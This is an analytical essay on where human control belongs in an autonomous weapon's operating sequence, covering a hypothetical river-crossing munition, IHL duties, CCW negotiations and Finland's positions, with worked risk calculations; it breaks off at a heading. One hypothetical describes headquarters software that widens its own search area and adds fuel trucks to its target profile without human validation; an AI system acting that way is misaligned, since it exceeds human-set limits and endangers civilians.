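# Where human control must be possible in an autonomous weapon's operating sequence, and the legal and ethical risks of having none

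## The steps between a decision to use force and its effect

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Diplomats usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The definition excludes systems that leave the choice of target to a person, such as a remotely piloted drone whose pilot picks the target and fires, a cruise missile that flies to coordinates a planner entered, or software that recommends targets to an officer who then decides. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, because a predefined sequence of actions can also produce autonomy, as Creutz notes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026).

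Some weapons of this kind already exist. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area in search of a target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that operators can launch the Harpy without knowing where any target is. It listens for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and dives into the source if they match. It is less clear whether an autonomous weapon has ever killed people it selected by itself. The most frequently mentioned case is a Turkish Kargu-2 drone that allegedly hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020, but according to Creutz neither states nor manufacturers seem willing to say whether it counts.

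Even with a Harpy, people make many decisions before it detonates. Governments disagree about how and when people must exercise control over such a weapon.

### The operating sequence

Suppose an army wants to keep enemy armoured vehicles away from a river crossing and has a loitering munition that hunts them. The munition and the figures for it are imaginary, but it works much like the Harpy, with a camera and a heat sensor in place of the radar receiver.

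Its operating sequence begins in design, years before the battle. Engineers choose the sensors and build the target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. For an armoured vehicle, the profile might combine a hull of a certain length, tracks, a turret and a hot engine. The engineers, or later the operators, also set how close a match must be before the weapon acts on it. With a low threshold the munition will dive on tractors, and with a high one it will fly past tanks under camouflage nets. At this stage the weapon runs only in tests. The engineers have time and test data, but they know nothing about the riverbank where it will be used or who will be there. Even with more time, they could include in a profile only what a sensor can measure. Sari makes this point about the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns before a strike what types of target look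 like. Its software matches visible features as proxies for the features that matter in law.

Mission planning involves people who know the particular war. A commander and staff decide whether this weapon suits the task, then set the mission framework, which limits the targets, area, duration and changes to the mission. Here they might allow only armoured vehicles, in a strip of five kilometres by eight on the far bank, for forty minutes, with one strike and no changes to the mission. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a draft of international rules, similarly lists limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. Under the draft, states should also ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention.

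The planners work from satellite pictures, scouts' reports and maps of the nearby villages. Some of this information is hours old, and they have no particular vehicle to plan against. In NATO's ordinary procedure, as Sari describes it, staff start with broad sets of targets and narrow them down. They locate a candidate, assemble what they know about it, test the intelligence and confirm that it is a lawful military objective. Just before the strike, the crew must positively identify the object in front of them as the target the staff approved. Planners who send out the munition can approve only a class of vehicle, and the rest of the narrowing happens while the munition is in the air.

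Activation is the moment a person sets the weapon to work, after which it can select and engage targets on its own. The operator checks the latest reports and decides whether to launch. If the weapon has no radio link, this is the last decision anyone makes about the attack. The operator knows the mission framework and roughly what the weapon can do. But in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) call it a core problem that the user does not know which target the weapon will strike, when, or exactly where, because something in the surroundings triggers the strike. A gunner aiming at a tank knows all three. Boulanin and colleagues also count activation as the start of the attack in law, since from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. A rival view is that the attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects something.

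The munition then circles over the strip while its software compares each warm, vehicle-sized object with the profile. If the radio link holds, an operator may watch the video, steer the munition elsewhere or call it back. If the enemy jams the link, or the planners chose radio silence, the operator can do none of these. The munition's sensors still record the riverbank as it is now, but its software only checks whether the readings fit the profile. The operator would understand a white flag, but may have only an hour-old picture of the riverbank and so not see that someone is waving one.

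Selection means choosing a particular object or person as the target. Suppose three vehicles come down the road: a tractor, an armoured ambulance and an infantry fighting vehicle. The tractor scores low. The ambulance has tracks, a long hull and a hot engine, so it may score nearly as high as the fighting vehicle unless the engineers trained the software to recognise a red cross. The software selects the first vehicle to pass the threshold. An operator with a live picture and a few seconds to act could reject the ambulance as a target.

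Sari argues that selection is only partly the machine's decision, because humans have already settled the target category, the profile and the confidence a match requires. The weapon still has to establish that a particular object belongs to the category, which is a significant part of selection. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, Sari writes, does not tell anyone whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

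In the engagement step, the weapon applies force to the target. The munition dives, and its tracker keeps the vehicle in view for the last few seconds. An operator may still be able to abort if the link works and the design allows it. The Harpy aborts automatically if the radar it is attacking stops emitting. During the dive, the sensors take in little besides the target, so they may not detect a bus that pulls up alongside.

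If forty minutes pass without a match, the munition destroys or disarms itself, and the sequence ends without a strike. Under the rolling text, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it has a mechanism for ending its own mission. After a strike, people try to find out what the munition hit, if they have any means of seeing it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Creutz defines the three usual terms for the human role by what a person can do once the system is running. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each use of force. With a human *on* the loop, a person monitors the weapon and can step in. With humans *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation.

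An army could fly the same munition in any of these ways, by requiring the operator to press a key before every dive, letting the munition dive unless the operator presses a key, or switching the radio off. The terms therefore describe the mission at least as much as the munition, and which term applies can change in flight. If a munition launches with a human on the loop, the human is out of the loop as soon as the enemy jams the link, unless the designers made the munition break off its attack when it loses the link.

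"Out of the loop" also covers two different cases. Dutch policy separated them early, as Kayser and Denk showed in *Keeping Control* (2017), the peace organisation PAX's survey of European governments' positions.

Nobody can stop a munition that flies with its radio off, but people chose its target profile, the strip of riverbank where it operates and the forty minutes it has there, and a person decided to launch it. The Dutch government called such weapons simply "autonomous" and included the Harpy among them. The government maintained that humans still exercise control in "the wider loop" of the targeting process, by programming the characteristics of the targets and by deciding to deploy the weapon.

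Now imagine the other case, in which no commander considered the river crossing. Software at headquarters identifies the crossing as a military objective, picks the hour and launches the munition. When the munition detects no armour, the software widens the search area and adds fuel trucks to the target profile. No human set or validated those bounds. The Dutch term for such a system was "fully autonomous", meaning that it learns, formulates its own rules of conduct and carries out the entire targeting process, from choosing the military objective to choosing the time and place of deployment. In 2017 the Dutch government held that no such weapon existed and thought one unlikely within the next few decades.

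The vocabulary is not settled. Creutz uses "fully autonomous" for any weapon that a human only has to switch on, which would include both munitions. The phrase "fully autonomous operation" is more useful in the narrower sense of operation with no human validation or intervention at any step, including setting or changing the mission. An objection that rules out the second munition may not rule out the first, so it helps to ask which one a speaker means.

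### The law that applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever the weapon. Three of its duties come up constantly in this debate, and Boulanin and colleagues set them out with their sources in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
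- Proportionality: they must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful and to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the harm would be disproportionate.

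These duties bind people, not the munition. This is already a problem in the riverbank example, because some of the facts that the duties depend on, such as the ambulance on the road, become known only after the last human decision.

### Where states negotiate, and over what

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons. Its parties banned blinding lasers in 1995. They held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed the subject since 2017. The group is also open to states outside the treaty and to international and non-governmental organisations, as Blanchard and Goussac (2025) note in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Both the convention's parties and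 the group decide by consensus, so even one state can block a decision that nearly all the others want. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and others kept the 128 parties from opening treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

For most of this time the delegates have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). France once proposed a very narrow one, which Kayser and Denk quote. Under it, a LAWS implied "a total absence of human supervision", with no link to the military chain of command. It would probably teach itself, and it could select targets independently of the criteria its programmers had set. France expressly excluded remotely operated weapons, supervised weapons and existing automatic systems. The broad definition covers any weapon that selects and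 engages targets without human intervention. The rolling text of December 2025 follows this approach, adding "identify" before "select" and "engage". Under that text, a weapon still counts as a LAWS when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

The river-crossing munition is almost certainly not a LAWS under the French definition, since it never departs from the profile its makers gave it, but it plainly is one under the broad definition. A state could therefore support a ban on LAWS in the French sense without giving up anything in its arsenal, while a ban on everything under the broad definition would include the Harpy.

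The GGE moved further towards the broad view in the final report it adopted on 4 September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood its working definition. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between kinds of instruction. If people name a category, such as "armoured vehicles in this strip", and leave the system to determine which objects in it to strike, the weapon remains within the definition. The case is different if the attackers have identified a particular formation, such as six vehicles that a scout is watching at a bridge, because people have then already determined the group of targets.

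## What Finland argues, and what "early" means

Finland wants to outlaw weapons that no human controls, but keep some weapons that no human is controlling when they strike. It can hold both views because it places much of the human control early in the operating sequence.

Finland's warning about uncontrolled weapons dates back at least to 15 November 2017, when it told the GGE's first meeting that weapons "where humans are completely out of the loop would pose serious risks", both ethical and legal, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries' positions. Loosely paraphrased, the rest of Finland's position is that human control must be available early in targeting and engagement. The word *early* appears neither in the joint paper Finland signed in 2022 nor in its 2024 submission to the United Nations, and PAX quoted no such wording from Finland's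 statements of 2018 and 2019. These texts support the more specific position that people must set the limits of the mission and approve any substantial change to it, but need not stay in contact with the weapon the whole time.

### The statements of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 Estonia and Finland gave the GGE a joint working paper on how to categorise autonomous weapons. *Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck, 2018), an update of PAX's survey of European governments, quotes the working paper's main definitions. Automation means known, pre-programmed responses within a defined task. Autonomy means that a system performs its given tasks "in a self-sufficient and self-governing manner". Independence would mean that the system decides the ultimate goals of its functioning. Estonia and Finland admitted that the line between automated and autonomous functioning is not clear-cut.

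At the river crossing, a munition is automated, or close to it, if it flies a fixed pattern and dives on whatever matches its target profile. It is autonomous if it plans its own route and search within the strip. The headquarters software is independent if it decides by itself that the crossing is worth attacking. Finland's later ban applies mostly to independent systems.

The two governments held that humans must keep ultimate control over decisions of life and death, but denied that any separate rule of international law requires this. They treated control as a means, probably an indispensable one, of keeping violence within the law. They therefore left its timing open, writing that control can be meaningful without being "exercised contemporaneously with the delivery of force".

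This is the closest Finland's record comes to a claim about timing, and the claim is only that control need not coincide with the strike. It doesn't specify when control must happen instead, so the gap could be two seconds or two days. Estonia and Finland did worry about the gap, though, and called it crucial that whoever defines the task and authorises lethal force understands the delay and the dynamics of the situation. A commander would therefore have to ask how much the riverbank can change in the forty minutes after launch, which will depend on whether the road is empty at night or busy on market day.

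Estonia, speaking for itself that year, gave more of the argument. It described design, testing, deployment, and command and control as "touchpoints" that together must provide enough control, and thought the decision to use the weapon in a conflict was perhaps the most critical of them. It also argued that people sometimes gain control over force by giving up some of their ability to adjust it, as they do with precision-guided munitions. The example is only half convincing, because guidance brings a bomb closer to a spot its crew chose, while the operator at the river does not know which vehicle the munition will hit.

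Finland also spoke on its own behalf at both GGE sessions of 2018, on 9 and 10 April and on 27 and 29 August, according to the speakers' lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). It held that human control is "context specific" and "varies throughout the weapons operating cycle", and that its kind and degree depend heavily on the weapon and the circumstances. This alone commits Finland to very little, because control that varies can fall to nothing. But Finland added that when an operator can do less to steer or stop a weapon, the people who design and make it "must exert more control and bear greater responsibility", so control that people lose late in the sequence has to be made up earlier.

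Finland also tied the length of the gap to trust. It argued that armed forces may authorise only trusted systems to carry out tasks that humans have defined. As technology develops, the "trusted space of operation", which includes limits such as the time window and the geographical area, may grow, and Finland did not say how far. For example, an army that trusts its munition over forty square kilometres for forty minutes might one day trust it over a province for a week.

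*Convergence?* (Kayser and Beck, 2019) records that Finland repeated the sentence about the operating cycle almost word for word in 2019. It probably did so on 26 March, when, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), it spoke in the debate on the human element. This time it added two conditions. Ethically, control must be sufficient to preserve human agency and uphold moral responsibility for decisions to use force. The operator must also have enough information about the weapon, the operating environment and how the two interact, and must understand them.

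The condition about information limits how early humans can exercise control. Good design alone cannot meet it, because the engineers do not know the riverbank where the weapon will be used. Someone who knows the place has to take part, at mission planning or activation at the earliest. Finland did not draw this conclusion, but it follows from what Finland asked for.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scientists and other scholars, thought this way of counting control was wrong. In a statement that Elke Schwarz delivered at the August 2018 session, ICRAC (2018) agreed with Estonia and Finland that complex definitions of autonomy are unproductive, but insisted that weapons review and good design are not human control. The munition with its radio switched off meets none of the conditions that ICRAC considered ideal. For every attack, a commander would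 have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to anything that had changed since the planning. Someone would think actively about each target, with time to deliberate, and could quickly abort the attack.

ICRAC and the two governments disagree about what control is for. If its purpose is to make attacks lawful, any step that makes an unlawful attack less likely counts towards control, including a good test programme. ICRAC held that people cannot delegate responsibility for life-and-death decisions to a machine, or to the process that designed and reviewed it, which implies that even a flawless test record would not count towards control.

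### The joint paper of 2022

On 9 August 2022 Finland joined six other states in a much more detailed working paper (Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, 2022). It proposed a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. States would outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". For other lethal weapons with autonomous features, they would retain appropriate human control throughout the life cycle by ensuring that humans "will be in a position to" do certain things at each phase.

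During development, humans test how reliable and predictable the system is and review whether it can comply with IHL. During deployment, they define and validate the rules of engagement and a precise framework for the mission, including its objective, the types of target, and limits in space and time. When they use the weapon, they exercise judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, "and thus take critical decisions over the use of force". The seven states included in this human approval for any substantial change to the mission's parameters, as well as communication links and the ability to deactivate the system when necessary, "unless technically not feasible".

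This is a stronger demand for late control than anything in Finland's statements of 2018 and 2019, because it places human decisions in the phase of use. The last phrase weakens the demand considerably, because a manufacturer can make deactivation technically infeasible by leaving out the radio receiver, and the paper contains no test for whether the reason for doing so was good enough.

The exception seems to apply only to deactivation, so the list includes communication links without any condition. Kayser and Beck report that in 2018 France, one of the seven states, argued that even intermittent links let the chain of command interact with the system. The seven may well have meant links of this kind.

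Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg had already taken a different position. Their paper of March 2019, which Kayser and Beck reproduce, listed characteristics that would each be problematic alone. One was the ability to redefine the mission without human intervention, which Finland also rejects. But the list also included the ability to run through a targeting cycle and apply lethal force without any human intervention, and an autonomous mode that cannot be interrupted or deactivated. Under the last of these, a munition with no radio is a problem however carefully the commander chose the strip and the forty minutes, whereas the seven states allowed for such a munition.

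### The submission of May 2024

Finland (2024) states its own view most clearly in a two-page submission to the UN Secretary-General, sent on 16 May in response to a request from the General Assembly. Finland would outlaw autonomous weapons "that operate without any form of human involvement" and outside a responsible human chain of command. By this it means systems that can set their own objectives, and systems that can modify or execute their programme or mission without human validation.

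The bracket is badly punctuated, and its grammar leaves unclear what a human must validate. It could be the execution of the mission, or it could be only the initial programme or the mission framework, which the weapon may then execute alone. The difference matters because every autonomous weapon executes a mission framework. If people must validate the execution as it happens, the ban covers the river munition whenever its radio is off, but not if their approval of the strip, the profile and the forty minutes is enough.

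A footnote makes the second reading far more likely. In it, Finland writes that meaningful human involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection", provided that compliance with IHL "has otherwise been ensured". So validation before launch must be enough in at least some cases. In the main text, Finland also writes that it is vital for humans to retain the decision on the use of force. For a mission with no link, that can only be the decision to launch, since no human makes a later one.

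Other words in the ban narrow it further. It covers only weapons that operate without *any* form of human involvement, so a single real act of validation may be enough to exempt a weapon. The weapon must also be outside a human chain of command, so an officer's order to launch probably exempts it too. The ban is strict in one respect, because it covers systems *capable of* setting their own objectives or changing their mission without being told to. The headquarters software that can add fuel trucks to the target profile would fall under it even when it added nothing.

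In the footnote, Finland defines autonomy in the same words it used with Estonia six years earlier, as performing given tasks in a self-sufficient and self-governing manner. It now adds that this includes freedom to plan the tasks and subtasks. The ban therefore applies to what the 2018 paper called independence, rather than to autonomy. It also applies to weapons that rewrite or carry out instructions no human has validated. This covers few weapons. France and Germany held in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and France saw no military use for systems beyond human supervision or command.

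Most of the control in Finland's scheme therefore comes from the rules for permitted weapons. The footnote requires a "specific and limited mission framework" that covers the setting of targets, limits in space and time, and human approval for any substantial modification of the mission's parameters. It also requires assurance that the weapon will act foreseeably. Suppose an army validated a munition's software at the factory, then deployed it with no limits on where or how long it could search for targets. The munition might escape the ban because humans validated the programme, but it would break the framework rule.

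The requirement to approve changes also explains how Finland can do without a constant link. Suppose the munition finds no armour in the strip and could usefully search the next valley. The operator can approve the move if the link is working. Otherwise, the munition keeps its existing permissions but must stay in the strip until the forty minutes run out. The weakness is that Finland does not define the "substantial" changes that need approval. Moving to another valley is surely substantial, but spending five extra minutes over the same road might not be, even though a bus could arrive in that time.

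Finland weakened its wording between 2022 and 2024. In 2022, it and six partners asked for "appropriate human control". Its 2024 submission asks for "appropriate levels of human involvement" and never uses the word *control*. A person who launches a munition is involved in what follows, even without controlling it. The submission also leaves out communication links and deactivation. These omissions shouldn't be given too much weight, since the submission is only two pages long and Finland has not withdrawn the 2022 paper. But a state that wanted a guaranteed way to stop the weapon would probably have mentioned it.

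### Possible or exercised, before activation or before engagement

Both "early" and "require human control" are ambiguous. "Early" can mean before activation, when no weapon is in the air, or before engagement, which would include the time when the munition is already circling and has perhaps selected a vehicle. Requiring human control can mean that control must be *possible*, so a person could decide or intervene, or that it must be *exercised*, so a person actually does.

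A human on the loop can exercise control before engagement, and a human in the loop does so before every dive. With humans out of the loop, people exercise control only before activation.

The mere possibility of control is worth very little before activation, but it can matter more after launch. An operator who watches the screen and does not press the abort key has, at least sometimes, made a decision. But if a commander could have limited the search area and did not, they have controlled nothing, because only fuel limits where the munition can go. A rule that control must be *available* early would therefore require almost nothing if "early" meant before activation, because somebody could always have set limits.

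Finland's texts avoid this trap, although they never spell out the distinction:

| Text | Before activation | Between activation and engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia–Finland paper, 2018 | People define the task and authorise force, with the delay in mind | Control need not coincide with the use of force |
| Finnish statements, 2018 and 2019 | Designers do more if the operator can do less; the operator must understand weapon and surroundings | Control varies with weapon and circumstances; no stated minimum |
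| Joint paper of the seven states, 2022 | People test the weapon and define and validate the mission framework | People judge legality and approve substantial changes; they can deactivate the weapon if technically feasible |
| Submission by Finland, 2024 | People set a specific and limited mission framework | People approve substantial changes; constant connection is not always necessary |

All of the papers support humans exercising control before activation. Only the 2022 paper clearly supports control that remains possible until engagement, and it makes an exception for the weapons where the issue is hardest. None of the papers requires a human to approve each strike. In both 2022 and 2024, Finland insists on a human decision after launch only for changes to the mission, so this requirement does not apply to a weapon that never changes its mission.

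So if "early" means before engagement, the paraphrase at the start of this history overstates the 2024 position. If "early" means before activation, the paraphrase gets the timing right but understates the duty, because Finland wants people to use the control, not merely have it.

### Why Finland puts control there

In the 2024 submission, Finland wants international rules to secure compliance with the law and reduce the risk of conflict, but insists that states must still be able to develop lawful capabilities for self-defence. It also presents regulation as a way of *enabling* new technology that complies with the law. This fits the view that Kayser and Denk attribute to Finland in 2017, that it was impossible to tell whether future systems could fully comply with IHL because nobody knew how the technology would develop. A government that holds this view has little reason to ban weapons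 for being autonomous.

Finland was franker about the military side a year later, in a submission on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Finland (2025) wrote that remotely operated and autonomous unmanned systems are becoming more important, and that a technological edge "can also compensate for numerical inferiority".

Finland's other main reason is that it wants as many states as possible to join, including those that develop, make and use autonomous weapons, because otherwise the instrument would change little in practice. This is presumably also why, in 2024, it left open whether the instrument should bind states legally or only politically. But a political declaration would weaken Finland's own scheme, because most of the human control in it comes from the compulsory mission framework, which would then not be legally compulsory.

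Finland does not explain why a constant connection is sometimes unnecessary, but the most likely reason is jamming. If the law required a live link at all times, an enemy could make a whole fleet of lawful weapons unusable by jamming it. Creutz lists the ability to operate under jamming among the advantages that states developing autonomous weapons claim for them. Finland's remark about numerical inferiority also seems to allude to Russia, with which it shares a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres, although the submission names no adversary.

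Finland may have kept the ban narrow so that producers could accept it, but this too is only an inference. It is based on the ban's wording, which is close to France's narrow definition of LAWS. France also argued in 2018 that humans must set the framework of the mission, as Finland's rules require.

This restraint has helped keep France and Germany aligned with Finland. Both joined Finland in the 2022 paper and again in the working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted on behalf of 44 states in November 2025. It has achieved much less with the largest military powers. Creutz expects soft law to make more progress with them than a treaty would, but also describes Russia as opposed to both. Finland's argument for a mild instrument works only for producers that would join one, and Russia, the producer that matters most to Finland, does not look likely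 to.

### Criticism from Finnish civil society

Finland's new coalition government went further in June 2019, when it published a programme that sought to ban weapons systems based on artificial intelligence, as Human Rights Watch noted. Three months earlier, Finland's delegates in Geneva had told the GGE that they were keen to begin negotiating a political document. By 2024, under a later government, Finland was arguing that regulation should address only uses that are incompatible with IHL, not specific technologies.

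In May 2024, six peace and civil society groups, including the Peace Union of Finland and the Committee of 100, answered the same UN request as the government. These Finnish civil society organizations (2024) also want a two-tier approach, but with much broader prohibitions. They would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people.

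The organisations' ban on targeting people is a sharper break with the government because it does not depend on timing. If the river munition had a target profile for soldiers on foot, and the narrow strip, the forty minutes and the careful commander stayed the same, Finland's proposed ban would not cover it. The organisations would prohibit it because a machine "does not understand that it is killing" and so must never be given a decision about life and death. If that is the objection, planning before launch cannot answer it. Moving human control later would not help much either, unless a person chose the target, in which case the weapon would no longer be autonomous.

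The two sides are closer on responsibility than they look. The organisations find it problematic to hold someone responsible for a weapon they cannot adequately control. Finland had recognised the same difficulty in 2018, when it proposed that designers and manufacturers bear more responsibility as the operator's control shrinks. The organisations doubt that this sort of arrangement would give victims and their families an explanation or justice.

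The organisations also reject the government's reasoning about participation. They write that "We need a treaty even if not all states decide to join it" and argue that a handful of militarised states should not dictate everyone's future. Human Rights Watch cites the 1997 treaty on antipersonnel landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions as models for negotiating outside a blocked forum. Waiting for the great powers has produced little, so the organisations have the stronger argument where those powers are concerned. Their submission is weaker on defence. They warn of an arms race and a lower threshold for going to war, but do not discuss the government's main worry, which is what Finland would give up by renouncing weapons that a larger neighbour keeps.

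The two sides also disagree about what has already happened in Ukraine. The government's 2024 defence report referred to military operations there that were independent of humans. Sadankomitea (2025), the Finnish Committee of 100, objected to this wording in its comments on the report. It wrote that the human role had shrunk and weapons had become more autonomous, but that there was no proof that anyone in Ukraine had carried out a military operation entirely independent of humans. If Sadankomitea is right, the practice Finland proposes to outlaw has not yet occurred in Ukraine, and all the weapons already in use there would come under the rules for permitted systems.

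## Control set before the weapon is activated

Most of the control in Finland's scheme comes from limits that people set before the weapon is in the air. The limits cover what it may attack, where, for how long and how often, and how far it may depart from its instructions. Each limit rules out some strikes, and the weapon chooses among the rest. The amount of control depends on how many wrong strikes are still possible within the limits and how long the facts behind the limits stay true, both of which planners can estimate at least roughly.

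### Design and testing

Engineers choose the sensors and the matching software, and decide which settings the army will be able to change. They can also build in fail-safes. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some existing weapons cancel their mission or destroy themselves in situations their programming does not allow. In a speech to the GGE, Richard Moyes of the non-governmental organisation Article 36 called this kind of control "control by design" and contrasted it with "control in use", which depends on the place and the moment (Moyes, 2019, *Article 36 statement on human control to the UN discussions*).

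In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists what a weapon's performance depends on. The target profile has to fit the legal definition of a military objective, the sensor has to detect the right features, the software has to work reliably, and the strike has to land where it should. Engineers can measure most of this on a test range, but whether the profile fits the definition is a legal question.

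Even the measurable part takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the river-crossing munition would wrongly match fewer than two in every thousand civilian vehicles, an army would have to show the software about 1,500 different civilian vehicles without a single false match. A munition that wrongly matched exactly two in every thousand would still pass that test about 5% of the time. If one tractor matched, the army would need about 2,400 vehicles in total for the same confidence. The result would also apply only to conditions like those of the test, so a trial in July sunshine would be weak evidence of how the software would classify a muddy lorry at dusk.

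Test samples also don't show how an enemy will behave. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, partly because opponents hack them, feed them false signals and put out decoys. Fail-safes are not much help, because if the software misclassifies a tractor as a tank, it registers a successful match and nothing triggers the fail-safe.

### The target profile

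The target profile defines which kinds of object the weapon can attack, and the software determines whether the object on the road is one of them. Moyes argued that because every profile is a simplification, a commander has to know what else it might match, as well as what it is meant to match.

A strike can be wrong even when the target correctly matches the weapon's target profile. An infantry fighting vehicle whose crew is surrendering still has its tracks, turret and hot engine. The problem is worse for objects that are military targets only because of how they are being used. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites an example from the British military manual: an enemy headquarters stops being a lawful target once the formation moves elsewhere. The building would look the same the next day, so it would still match its profile.

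The ICRC therefore wants users to choose only types of target whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. Warships and incoming missiles meet this condition because they are military by nature, but a bridge, an example from Boulanin and colleagues, does not. In August 2026 the ICRC recommended that the GGE restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. At the river crossing, this restriction would permit a target profile for tanks but not one for the pick-up trucks that soldiers are driving.

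### The area, with a worked example

Every object inside the area that fits the target profile is at risk, so the value of an area limit depends on who else is there. The figures below are invented.

Suppose the commander at the river crossing shortens the strip to five kilometres by four, or 20 km². On average there are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the software wrongly matches two in every thousand. Then:

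expected wrongful matches = area × civilian vehicles per km² × chance of a false match = 20 × 5 × 0.002 = 0.2

The strip contains a hundred civilian vehicles, and each has a 99.8% chance of not matching. The chance that none matches is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful match. So software that is right about 99.8% of civilian vehicles would still endanger somebody in nearly one mission out of five. If the commander halves the area again, the expected number of wrongful matches falls to 0.1 and the chance of at least one falls to about 9.5%. In the original forty square kilometres, that chance would have been 33%.

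Halving the area also halves the ground on which the munition can find tanks, so it's better to exclude the places with the most vehicles that could be wrongly matched. Suppose fifty of the hundred vehicles are in a village that covers two square kilometres. If the planners exclude the village, the chance of a wrongful match falls to 9.5%, as it does when they halve the area, but the munition can still search eighteen of the twenty square kilometres.

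Drawing that boundary requires finding out where civilians normally are. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, describes how armed forces used intelligence and reconnaissance to establish the normal pattern of civilian activity. Efforts of this kind reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. This is encouraging for control before activation because the work happens before the attack.

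The calculation assumes that the same vehicles stay in the area, that the munition checks each one once, and that its errors are independent, so one false match doesn't make another more likely. In real traffic, vehicles come and go. If new vehicles replaced the old ones every forty minutes, the munition would check six hundred vehicles in a four-hour flight instead of a hundred, and the chance of a wrongful match would rise to about 70%.

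An area limit also fails if the munition's estimate of its position is wrong. If an enemy transmits false navigation signals, the munition's software may calculate that it is inside the boundary when it is actually above the village.

Armies sometimes control the area itself by keeping civilians out. Boulanin and colleagues mention the radio warnings that keep civilian ships and aircraft away from air-defence systems, and the fences and signs around minefields. The fences and signs did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

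### Duration, and how a judgement ages

Within a time limit, the machine still determines exactly when to strike, and the riverbank may have changed since the commander judged it.

Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a relevant change occurs once every two hours on average. It might be a bus pulling up, a crew surrendering or friendly troops crossing the river. If the changes are independent and occur at a constant rate of 0.5 an hour, the chance of at least one within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−0.5*t*), where e is about 2.718.

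| Time since launch | Chance that the scene has changed, if the last look was at launch | The same, if the last look was an hour before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12% | 46% |
| 40 minutes | 28% | 57% |
| 4 hours | 86% | 92% |

The right-hand column shows that a short flight is not enough by itself. The judgement becomes less reliable from the moment somebody last looks at the riverbank, so any delay before launch counts as well as the flight time. To keep the chance of a change below 5%, the munition would have to finish within about six minutes of that last look.

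A strike can still be lawful after the scene changes. The bus may stop a kilometre from the nearest tank, and some changes, such as the evacuation of the village, make a strike safer. The percentages measure only the chance that the place no longer matches the commander's judgement of it.

The constant rate is probably the least realistic assumption. The road may be empty at three in the morning and full on market day, and a single explosion can change the traffic for hours. Changes are also not independent, because people who flee usually flee together.

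Some governments have treated tight limits as what makes a weapon acceptable, or at least keeps someone answerable for it. Kayser and Denk report that Norway did not count existing, highly automatic weapons as "fully autonomous" if they operated within "tightly constrained spatial and temporal limits". Italy argued that an operator remains accountable for a system if people have programmed its target type, area and time. The Norwegian statement contains no figure, but fifteen minutes over twenty square kilometres would presumably be tight enough, while four hours might not be.

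### The number of engagements

A cap on strikes reduces the damage a mistake can do but does not make the first mistake less likely. The river munition destroys itself when it strikes, so its design limits it to one strike. Planners would have to set a cap for a reusable drone with ten bombs.

The cap matters most when errors are not independent. Suppose the hundred civilian vehicles are lorries in ten convoys, and the ten lorries in each convoy are identical, so either all of them match the profile or none does. The expected number of wrongful matches is still 0.2, but the chance of having any falls to about 2%, and when it happens ten lorries match at once. A cap of one strike limits the drone to hitting one lorry when it may otherwise bomb the whole convoy.

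The ICRC treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack, and holds that each attack begins at activation. Whoever launches the drone would therefore have to judge up to ten attacks in advance. The later ones are the hardest to judge, because the first bomb may bring rescuers to the road.

A cap on each weapon does not limit the whole operation. If the army sends ten munitions over ten similar strips, the expected number of wrongful matches is two, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. Each officer who approved a launch would have accepted a risk of only 18%, so someone higher in the chain of command has to assess the combined risk.

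The combined effects of weapons in a swarm are harder to estimate because the weapons interact. The ICRC notes that complex swarms may behave in ways that planners can predict only as a range of probabilities, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects.

### Rules for changing the mission

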